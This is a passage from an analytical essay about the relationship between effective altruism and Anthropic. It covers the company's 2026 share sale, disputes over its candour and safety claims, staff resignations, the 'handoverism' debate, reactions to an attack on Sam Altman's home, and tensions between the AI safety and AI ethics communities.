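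Giving also seems to have come up in recruitment. In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), a former Anthropic employee recalls an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He couldn't tell whether the job offer depended on his answer. This is one man's recollection from when the company was much smaller, but if interviewers asked other candidates the same question, Askell's remark is hard to accept as a description of Anthropic's early years.

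Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) opens with the company's public purpose and its unusual system of voting shares. The opening pages describe the Trust as independent and its members as people with no financial stake in the company and with knowledge of subjects such as national security and AI safety. These pages do not mention effective altruism, although the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism had been a member of the Trust.

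A prospectus is a legal document, and few companies open one by discussing their founders' philosophy. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the company, reads the filing closely and finds the same caution about more relevant matters. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's lawyers and executives were toning down everything unusual about the company, not just effective altruism.

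### The dispute over candour

On 30 March 2025, someone using the name burner2 posted a collection of most of the then-known ties between Anthropic and effective altruism on the Effective Altruism Forum. The title of the post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), borrows the words OpenAI's board used about Sam Altman when it dismissed him. burner2 complained that a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would imagine a company like Google, where one occasionally meets an effective altruist in the cafeteria, but did not mind that the Amodeis declined the label. burner2 also thought that people who were evasive about facts anyone could look up might be less honest when more was at stake.

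Some Forum users defended Anthropic. One argued that "effective altruism" can mean either a social circle or a wish to do good, and that Daniela Amodei had only denied belonging to the circle. He counted 44 words in dispute and argued that Wired's readers had not been misled about much, because the article described Anthropic's ties to effective altruism right beside the quotations. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knows many colleagues who do, found the quotations misleading when read on their own and would not have made those statements. But the employee also thought almost anyone would look bad if a journalist searched their public statements for the most hypocritical ones.

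Another defender compared Anthropic to a firm that happens to employ many Mormons. If its executives called it "a Mormon company", customers and staff would reasonably treat it differently. On this view, an executive should be open about her own history but decline to speak for the company, which is roughly the opposite of what Daniela Amodei did.

Her claim not to be "the expert" was the hardest to defend. Critics cited her husband's career and the couple's wedding website, which described their excitement about effective altruism. Her defenders rightly replied that marriage doesn't make someone an expert, but she had plainly known the movement well. Several readers thought quoting a wedding website was unfair, whatever it proved. One of them, who had tried to recruit leaders for EA organisations, said candidates had turned down jobs because they didn't want Forum users discussing their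 private lives.

burner2 was right that the remarks were misleading, but two remarks in one article are thin evidence for the "communications decision" that the post suspects. The earlier statements had been more open. So was a later one, in which Daniela Amodei compared her position to that of someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some ways but has no political affiliation. That admits the shared ideas and denies the membership, and most of burner2's supporters would probably have accepted it the first time. Nothing about the company's ties had changed in between. Some Forum users put the improvement down to the mockery that the Wired interview had attracted.

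Other critics were more worried about fairness than honesty. They argued that people who get ideas, staff and money from a movement and then deny the connection leave the remaining members to defend it. If everyone with a good reputation does this, the movement's reputation gets worse, which gives others more reason to deny the connection too.

Outsiders have a different interest in disclosure. If effective altruists expect Anthropic's employees to fund their projects, they may be more lenient toward the company, or harsher toward OpenAI, when they advise governments. A commenter compared this with Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Nobody should ask effective altruists for an impartial opinion of Asana, the commenter argued, but that hardly matters because they have no special interest in office software, whereas they do claim special knowledge of AI.

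### Five reasons for saying "EA-adjacent"

Someone who declines to be called an effective altruist may fear the stigma, feel betrayed by the movement's leaders, be unsure which faction the name refers to, disagree with the ideas, or want to look impartial. People would behave somewhat differently depending on their motive.

| Reason | When people would start avoiding the name | What they would say among friends | How they would explain it |
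|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of stigma | November 2022, and after each later scandal | They would still use the name | Vaguely in public, by reputation in private |
| Betrayal by leaders | As facts about the leaders came out | The same or worse | By naming people and what they did |
| Confusion over factions | Gradually, as AI took up more of the movement | They would hesitate there too | "It depends what you mean" |
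| Disagreement | Whenever they changed their minds | The same as in public | With a specific objection |
| Wish to look impartial | On taking a public or corporate role | They would use the name off duty | By the demands of the job |

Fear of stigma is the best-supported explanation for why people distanced themselves from effective altruism after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Surveys found that many more people distanced themselves from the name than from the ideas. People who had called themselves effective altruists before the collapse began to say they were "adjacent" while doing the same work with the same colleagues. Most of the AI safety experts who answered a 2023 questionnaire wanted organisations to drop the brand, though they thought contact with the movement improved people's work.

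FTX alone can't explain why people still avoid the name four years later. The memory of it has faded in some ways. Robinson says "We're on an up right now" in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), citing attendance at a New York conference that October. But people have since had new reasons to be embarrassed by the name. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, many people in the industry believed that effective altruists had attempted a coup. By late 2026, a White House memo had accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had placed organisations tied to it in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". An AI executive with business in Washington now has more to fear from the label than in 2023, for reasons that have little to do with FTX.

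Some effective altruists have argued that the fear was always out of proportion. The movement lost more than half of its expected money and its most famous supporter within a few days, which badly shook people who had built their lives around it. They felt guilty about a fraud they could not have prevented and assumed that strangers blamed them for it, though most strangers had never heard of effective altruism. One Forum user guessed in 2025 that perhaps 20% of people in the technology industry would recognise the name, and another answered that the share was surely higher in Silicon Valley's AI companies. The argument had some force then, although even an exaggerated fear can change what people say. The argument became much less convincing in autumn 2026, when The Economist put effective altruism on its cover and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult".

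Betrayal explains fewer of the public cases, although the timing fits. Many effective altruists had already lost trust in their leaders by March 2023, when Time reported that several people had warned those leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX failed. But people who feel betrayed usually say by whom, and they don't go on working with the people responsible. Anthropic hired Karnofsky and had Robinson as a trustee, so its founders can't have felt very betrayed. The explanation probably fits some people who cared mainly about global poverty. They had watched Bankman-Fried's foundation spend heavily on other causes, and they were more likely to distance themselves than people who favoured AI. Others who felt betrayed may have left the movement, and so be missing from surveys and magazine articles.

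The question "Are you an effective altruist?" is confusing because the person asking may be thinking of mosquito nets, shrimp welfare, superintelligent machines or Bankman-Fried. Robinson told eNCA that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that it would be false to equate it with effective altruism because global health has received much more money for many years. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and attended the New York conference, called the movement "values-based" and "not an identity-based movement". Shazeda Ahmed's acquaintances who wore the movement's clothing but declined to call themselves effective altruists may have had similar difficulty with the label before FTX collapsed.

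However, a person who is confused can easily say so or mention the parts they agree with, and calling effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term" does neither. People can also take advantage of the confusion by adopting a private definition. Someone who decides that a real effective altruist is a ruthless utilitarian who considers no other point of view can honestly deny being one. But a reporter who asks whether someone is an effective altruist most likely means the people who go to the conferences and write on the Forum, and will take the answer as a denial of being one of them.

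Disagreement is the most respectable reason and should be the easiest to detect, because a person who has rejected an idea can usually name it. The reader in their forties did so easily. Some of Taillandier's interviewees also objected to longtermism well before FTX collapsed. Dario Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic is "not a company that believes a certain set of things" about AI's dangers and that it treats them as an empirical question. This separates him from effective altruists who are already convinced that nobody should build such systems. But he was describing the company's attitude to AI. When interviewers asked about effective altruism itself, the Amodeis and their spokesperson talked about sympathy and mentioned no objections. The founders have also kept promising to give away most of their money.

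The wish to look impartial explains Anthropic's statements better than it explains the survey results. The company sells to people of all political and religious views. When Perrigo visited in 2024, Dario Amodei arrived late from a call with a senior government official, and several employees held security clearances. Civil servants and executives often decline to name a political party for the same reason, a comparison Daniela Amodei made herself. The motive doesn't depend on FTX, so it would also explain the spokesperson's claim that the siblings had never used the label, as would the older rationalist habit of keeping one's identity small.

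Being impartial sometimes requires disclosing a connection that makes a person look partial. A judge whose husband works for one of the parties, for example, has to tell the court. An executive who wants only to look impartial will say as little as possible about her husband's movement. But calling the movement's name outdated doesn't help her be impartial or look it, and she most likely just wanted to avoid the subject.

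For Anthropic, then, the most likely reasons are fear of stigma and the wish to look impartial. They are hard to tell apart because both would lead people to use the name with friends and avoid it with reporters. The timing helps a little, because if the siblings really never claimed the label, they had a reason to avoid it before 2022, but their public tone cooled only afterwards. A friendlier White House would help separate the two motives. Executives who fear stigma should then talk about effective altruism more warmly, while those who want to look impartial would give the same answer under any government.

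### Whether AI safety should become a separate field

In 2023, effective altruists began to seriously debate whether AI safety should drop the effective altruism name altogether, since it might drive people away. By then, ChatGPT had made AI a public concern and the collapse of FTX had made the movement's sponsorship awkward.

Supporters of separating AI safety from effective altruism want people to be able to enter the field as they would enter public health, without taking a position on a broader moral philosophy. They think a former official who knows how to inspect a data centre should not have to defend effective altruist views on shrimp welfare. Separation would also mean that a scandal in one group did less damage to the other. Some effective altruists would welcome it too, because they joined to fight malaria and people now ask them about AI.

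Opponents of a split fear that it would harm both sides. Effective altruists are supposed to keep comparing causes and to move when they find a better one. Opponents argue that people whose training, friends and salary are all in AI safety have much less reason to ask whether the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere, or whether a popular research programme achieves anything. The effective altruism movement would also lose many of its most committed members. Some already describe themselves simply as people who work on AI safety, and if enough of them leave, those who remain may have trouble attracting anyone who wants to choose between causes.

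Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who also attended the New York conference, may be an example of how the link to effective altruism can help AI safety. He at first found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was totally wrong. He believes that without those pioneers, nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. He may be giving them too much credit, since several famous computer scientists began to warn about AI in 2023 for their own reasons. Still, if the movement helped to change his mind, an AI safety field separate from effective altruism would have to reach people like him in some other way.

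Changing their names would not achieve much by itself for these organisations. Sacks attacks organisations tied to effective altruism, and he can find the ties in grant lists whatever the organisations call themselves. A real separation would need different donors, but for now the largest new group of potential donors is Anthropic employees, many of whom are effective altruists. A governance institute that removed "EA" from its website and then accepted their money would face the same accusation as before, and a new one of hiding its ties.

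The disagreement is partly about whether AI safety still needs effective altruism's habits of thought or has already absorbed the useful ones. Nobody seems to have checked which is true. It would help to compare projects founded by people from the movement with similar projects founded by others, and to see which more often published negative results or closed when their plans failed.

### Blame and branding

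William MacAskill's first public response to the FTX collapse is a good example of what Thomas Gieryn calls protection of autonomy. On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that effective altruists had stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral rules for years, and that Bankman-Fried had ignored this if he had misused customers' money. MacAskill pointed to passages in his own book and in the work of Toby Ord and Karnofsky that reject doing harm for the greater good. This response placed Bankman-Fried outside the movement's principles, even though he had been as central to the movement as anyone.

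The movement had some reason to worry about outside control. In December 2022 the Charity Commission for England and Wales opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures, the Centre for Effective Altruism's host charity. But MacAskill was also right about what he and the others had written, and he had written it before FTX collapsed, when he had no need of an excuse. His statement was true and also served his interests, and Gieryn found the same in most of the cases he studied.

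The critics of 2026 reject the distinction MacAskill drew. Shultz argues that Bankman-Fried showed what is wrong with a movement that encourages rich people to think they know better than everyone else. Stock thinks a general weakness of utilitarianism is that people can easily persuade themselves that a selfish act is for the common good. She repeats an earlier accusation that the movement justified mansions as a way to attract more rich donors. If these critics are right, effective altruists are mistaken to treat FTX as a branding problem, and dropping the name would only make the movement's flaw harder to see.

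One fraud is weak evidence against a moral theory, since many people who have never read philosophy also steal. But the case is somewhat stronger because Bankman-Fried did not act alone. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, were also effective altruists, and both pleaded guilty. A commenter on burner2's post concluded that effective altruists are no better than other people at resisting large amounts of money and power. This modest claim is fairly easy to accept, and it is a reason to take ordinary precautions, such as vetting donors and putting outsiders on boards, which a movement can neglect whether or not its reputation recovers.

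Robinson's remedy in 2026 was to explain effective altruists' ideas better. He told eNCA that the ideas are "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and he sees the attention since the summer as an opportunity to open up. He was responding to attacks about AI, not FTX, and some of those attacks do rest on misunderstandings. But Stock and Shultz object to things that effective altruists actually believe, and a clearer explanation might well make them object more.

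Gieryn's term "protection of autonomy" fits MacAskill's response much better than it fits the use of the label "EA-adjacent". The scientists Gieryn studied defended the reputation of a field they intended to stay in. John Tyndall, for example, wanted people to think better of science and did not distance himself from it. People who drop the EA label protect themselves or their employers and leave the movement's reputation to those who still use it.

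The theory also does little to explain what ordinary members did after the collapse. A profession protecting its autonomy should blame outsiders, but effective altruists spent months on their own public forum blaming their leaders, their culture and each other, often more harshly than the newspapers did. They could hardly have been trying to impress the public, since their posts gave reporters most of their material. Alberto Melucci's account fits better, because he expected members of a group in crisis to argue about what it stands for.

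Gieryn's observation that Tyndall described science differently to different rivals is more useful for understanding Anthropic. An Anthropic interviewer asked at least one recruit how much of his equity he would give away, an early employee told Wired that effective altruism was not a theme, and the prospectus described the trustees to investors by their areas of expertise. Each description is partly true, since most employees may well have no connection with effective altruism, while the founders, who hold most of the votes, plainly have several.

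## Disputes over AI companies, protest and violence

Anthropic's critics inside the AI safety community mostly care more about what its executives are building than about what they call themselves. Dario Amodei and many of the people who protest outside Anthropic's offices agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether someone who believes this should help build it. By late 2026 they were also arguing about who may speak for AI safety.

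### The case for working at an AI company

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team investigating how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the character and guiding principles of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he concedes most of what the company's opponents believe. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in this. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

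Carlsmith joined Anthropic because a leading AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can. Its researchers can study the most advanced models and publish what they find, and governments take its warnings unusually seriously. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do such things, and that their benefits outweigh its contribution to the race between companies. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that the comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any hope that depends on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

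Carlsmith also argues that a person can do good at a company that does more harm than good. An employee normally adds to whatever the company is doing, but someone working on safety may push in a better direction than the company as a whole. Carlsmith knows people at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic and thinks they are right to work there.

Campaigners for a pause argue that people should push for one from outside the AI companies, because the companies will resist it. Carlsmith supports a worldwide halt to building superintelligence until people understand how to build it safely. But he points out that a halt would give time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that evidence of danger gathered inside a company could help bring about a halt.

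He is less comfortable with some other objections. One is that so many safety researchers already work at Anthropic that the field may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company. He accepts that he is adding to this risk. To keep his independence, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He also plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.

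One reader asked why someone who helps evaluate Claude's principles should own shares that could lose value if he found a serious problem. An Anthropic employee answered that they had pledged half their equity to charity and had never noticed money affecting what they argued for inside the company. The employee thought the social effects of living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily distort a person's judgement ten times as much as money does. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right about social surroundings, a researcher who leaves Anthropic for a Berkeley non-profit may just take on the biases of a different group.

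### The case against

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, on the grounds that others would build it less safely, also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He does not claim to know whether building it for that reason is wrong.

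This is a strong argument because it starts from what the companies' leaders say they believe. If they are racing only because they can't stop the race, they should do everything they can to get it stopped and tell the public plainly how dangerous it is. Soares thinks Amodei has not been plain with the public. In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". That description contrasts with Carlsmith's estimate, which most people would call very high.

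Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) repeats an objection from Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR. If people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, you might think something was going wrong.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh, who quit Anthropic in the summer of 2026, tries to explain how the company could go wrong even if everyone there is sincere (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make AI more capable at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more powerful AI systems) as desirable. Each step is easy to justify if one believes Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. The same belief gives the company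 a reason to think badly of its rivals, because the more it trusts OpenAI, the weaker its excuse for racing against it.

Zarkesh thinks this affects individuals too. He says people "whose identities are so deeply rooted in altruism" find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that he did not see how much he had been rationalising until he left. His account is a good first-hand example of Melucci's point that emotional investment makes an identity hard to negotiate. People who leave are invested too, since they would like to think they were right to go.

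Carlsmith and Soares agree about the danger, and both would welcome a halt. They differ mostly over whether Anthropic would give up its lead when it mattered. Carlsmith himself wishes he were more confident that it would. Anthropic has since dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. But on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Zarkesh counts as a real sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

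In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, LessWrong user CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research. CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully worked-out plans and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' practices, but expects the lead to last less than a month.

Disagreement over strategy explains nearly all of these disputes. Carlsmith was writing for people who already shared his worries, and he wanted to keep their trust, so he explained how far taking his new job was an endorsement of his employer. He did not suggest that people who refuse such jobs care less about safety.

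### Who may call themselves safe

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its opponents published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and racing to build self-improving AI.

Soares signed it, as did Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Guillaume Verdon, who helped start a movement to build AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the Center had also signed, and it called the signatories "a rare coalition".

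Soares and Verdon want nearly opposite things, so a shared strategy can't explain this coalition. They share a wish to deny Anthropic the title of AI safety company. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but objects that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This fits Gieryn's theory well, since people doing boundary work should try hardest to exclude a neighbouring group that claims the same name. There is also a legitimate reason to start with Anthropic, because a company that lawmakers trust for an undeserved safety reputation can do more damage than one nobody trusts. Investors seem to have been undeterred, given how many shares they bought.

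Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A spokesperson responded that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

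In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) had already urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He contrasts this with the sober analysis that many people had done for years. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. This presents him as a sober voice to officials who might dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. Wild claims may also have caused a backlash, in which case his interest and his honest opinion would both lead him to say this.

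Amodei does not treat every critic as a doomer. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine things that made him doubt what Anthropic had become, including its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Amodei's long reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei called himself a fan of Calvin's work, admitted some mistakes and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against helping anyone make biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. From these two examples, Amodei seems much more willing to argue with people who question his decisions than with people who want to stop the enterprise.

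### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really understood the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press tell colleagues privately that they are afraid.

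His last post before leaving asks researchers at AI companies whether they will keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He thought that agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Reporters presented the Anthropic researcher who resigned as an insider with a warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) led with his job and his accusation. The next day, another article in Fortune (2026) connected his fears to similar concerns inside and outside the industry.

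Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", at first more or less accepted this version. A week later, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either company. According to Goertzel, Coxon chose his timing and used the group's skill with the media. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and his technical ability was real.

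Amodei gave Cooper another account, saying that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. According to Soares, Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Coxon's posts support his objection, since in them he names both companies and describes Anthropic's reasoning in some detail.

Goertzel's version and the reporters' can both be true. If Coxon feared AI before he took these jobs, his resignation is weaker evidence that seeing the work up close frightens people, and readers would want to know that. But an earlier fear would hardly affect his report of what colleagues say in private, and it would not affect his argument. People who resign in protest often get help with publicity from friends who agree with them. Coxon reportedly left two months before his equity would have vested, which suggests he meant what he wrote, though he also gained a very large audience.

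It mattered whether Coxon was seen as a witness or an activist because both the public and the government were paying attention. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. In October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had run a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown through political committees, charities and advocacy groups. Anyone who believes this can dismiss the next resignation without reading the reasons given for it. But organised money is common in politics, and opponents of AI regulation use it too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives,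 had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring.

Goertzel seems to reject the fear itself, so strategy does not explain his side of this dispute. A less specific resignation gave people much less to fight over and little reason to discredit the person resigning. In February, Mrinank Sharma left as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team and published a letter so general that Gizmodo mocked it as "extreme vagueposting" in *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*.

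The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who writes as an outsider with many friends in the community, would drop the question of Coxon's membership. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) uses the name "EA formation" for a cluster that runs from philanthropy and rationalism to parts of the AI companies. He argues that its boundaries are so porous that it is better to ask whose thinking its ideas have shaped than who belongs. He finds these people good at expressing doubt within a model, such as by moving from 80% confidence to 60%, but bad at doubting the model itself. That criticism may be fair, but his category includes both Coxon and many of the colleagues Coxon denounced, so it can't explain why they ended up on opposite sides.

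### Handing decisions to AI

In the magazine article *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies and too much sympathy for letting AI decide humanity's future, and that "humanists" should take over leadership of the opposition to those companies. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warns that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

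Williams has a point about money, because effective altruist projects may soon depend on donations from people who own Anthropic stock. But ties to the movement don't determine which side a person takes, since Soares comes from the same network and, if Goertzel is right, so does Coxon.

The argument over ceding control to AI became front-page news within a week. On 25 November, Madison Mills of Axios reported that executives at other companies were disputing a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had both argued for keeping humans in charge. Both compete with Anthropic, and the public they were addressing strongly dislikes the idea of AI in charge.

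In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Amodei said he had written hundreds of pages on the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Newsweek reported that he also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

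Amodei could truthfully deny that he supports surrendering free will while accepting the surrender of some decisions, which is a much smaller step. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) rejects the denial, citing Amodei's essays and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely mentions an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But he is no less critical of Anthropic's rivals, who he thinks are racing to build the same replacement for human beings without asking anyone's permission.

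Williams defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control of its future to an all-powerful AI. He repeats the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the companies. The figure probably depends heavily on what kind of AI people imagine, so a useful survey would ask separately about an ideal AI and the kind companies are likely to build. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects to an essay in which Scott Alexander considers a superintelligence with godlike intellect and benevolence, and concludes that people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Someone could agree with Alexander and still oppose giving power to any AI a company is likely to build, because nobody knows how to make or recognise the being he describes.

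In Melucci's terms, this disagreement concerns ends and not just strategy, because two people who both want a pause this year may want opposite things once AI is safe. The name "humanist" also recasts a dispute among people who fear extinction as one between those who side with humanity and everyone else, and few people would place themselves in the second group.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

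Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that his backpack contained a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Over about the previous two years, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

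PauseAI declared that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned it quickly, and no known faction of the community defended it. People who want to prevent deaths have an obvious moral reason to oppose firebombing a home, and that largely explains the response. They also had a practical reason. As with the breakaway rationalist groups, they had to show reporters, the police and possible supporters that a man who shared some of their beliefs did not act for them. PauseAI could hardly have gone on holding lawful protests if the public had thought he did.

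Condemning an attack after it happens is easy, so a group's treatment of violent talk among its own people is better evidence of where it stands on violence. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, over comments he had made, a little over two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced from a podcast on which he called burning down the AI companies' laboratories the "proper reaction" to their race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

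The attack delighted many people outside the community. Instagram users, often posting under their full names, asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. They were angry with AI executives for their own reasons, and most had no connection to AI safety.

### Opening the movement to other worries

Soares and PauseAI's Holly Elmore both spoke at the March 2026 protest, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Transformer argues that AI safety can't win this way and should join forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, says these problems all stem from a few investors and executives gathering enormous power without answering to anyone. Sherman wants ordinary people to make the case in their own communities.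 Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains video-makers to talk about AI risk, asks how a group without people like him could know what would benefit him.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement covering many AI issues would drop extinction risk before the others. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 survey. Both sides can cite this result, since it suggests that people campaigning on existential risk need allies and that those allies would have little reason to put it first.

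McCoy and Leicht disagree mostly about how coalitions behave, which experience could partly settle. Group identity also plays a part. Leicht describes a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are insiders and everyone else, and admits he has no solution. Singh complains that people in the field seldom try anything without firm proof that it will work. But insiders can change when they think their strategy has failed. Soares and Yudkowsky, who for years treated persuading the public as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February.

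Transformer also suggests that the attack on Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a movement that could turn their anger into political action. The case fits that explanation poorly, since the suspect had already found an organised campaign and posted on its server. The comparison with climate change is more persuasive, because activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

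The campaign against Anthropic's share sale is a small test of how far such alliances can go. Soares, Chowdhury and Verdon could sign the same paragraph because it condemned a company without proposing a law. A coalition that wanted Congress to pass a law would have to agree on what it should forbid.

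## Published disputes between AI safety and AI ethics

Rumman Chowdhury and Nate Soares signed the same statement against Anthropic in 2026, but their communities, AI ethics and AI safety, had fallen out over a letter in 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, recall that the letter's critics included other researchers who wanted to restrain the AI companies, among them Timnit Gebru. They thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm that the companies were already causing.

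### Gebru on the race to build AI

In 2020, before most people had heard of large language models, Gebru co-wrote a paper warning that they use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. She was then one of the leaders of Google's ethical AI team, and Google's managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She lost her job in the dispute and said she had been fired, though Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

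Wired published Gebru's (2022) *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Gebru describes effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement with alarming influence. She thought reporters had written plenty about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and too little about the movement's effect on AI research. In her view, it was driving a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'"

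The funding history partly supports her argument. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI in its early years, and Bankman-Fried had been a major investor in Anthropic. The founders of both companies said they feared dangerous AI, and both companies went on to build some of the most capable models in the world. It is harder to say how much slower the race would have been without them, since Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Meta joined the race without any help from effective altruists. Still, this part of her case has held up, and by 2026 Soares, who disagrees with her about a great deal, was accusing Anthropic of something similar.

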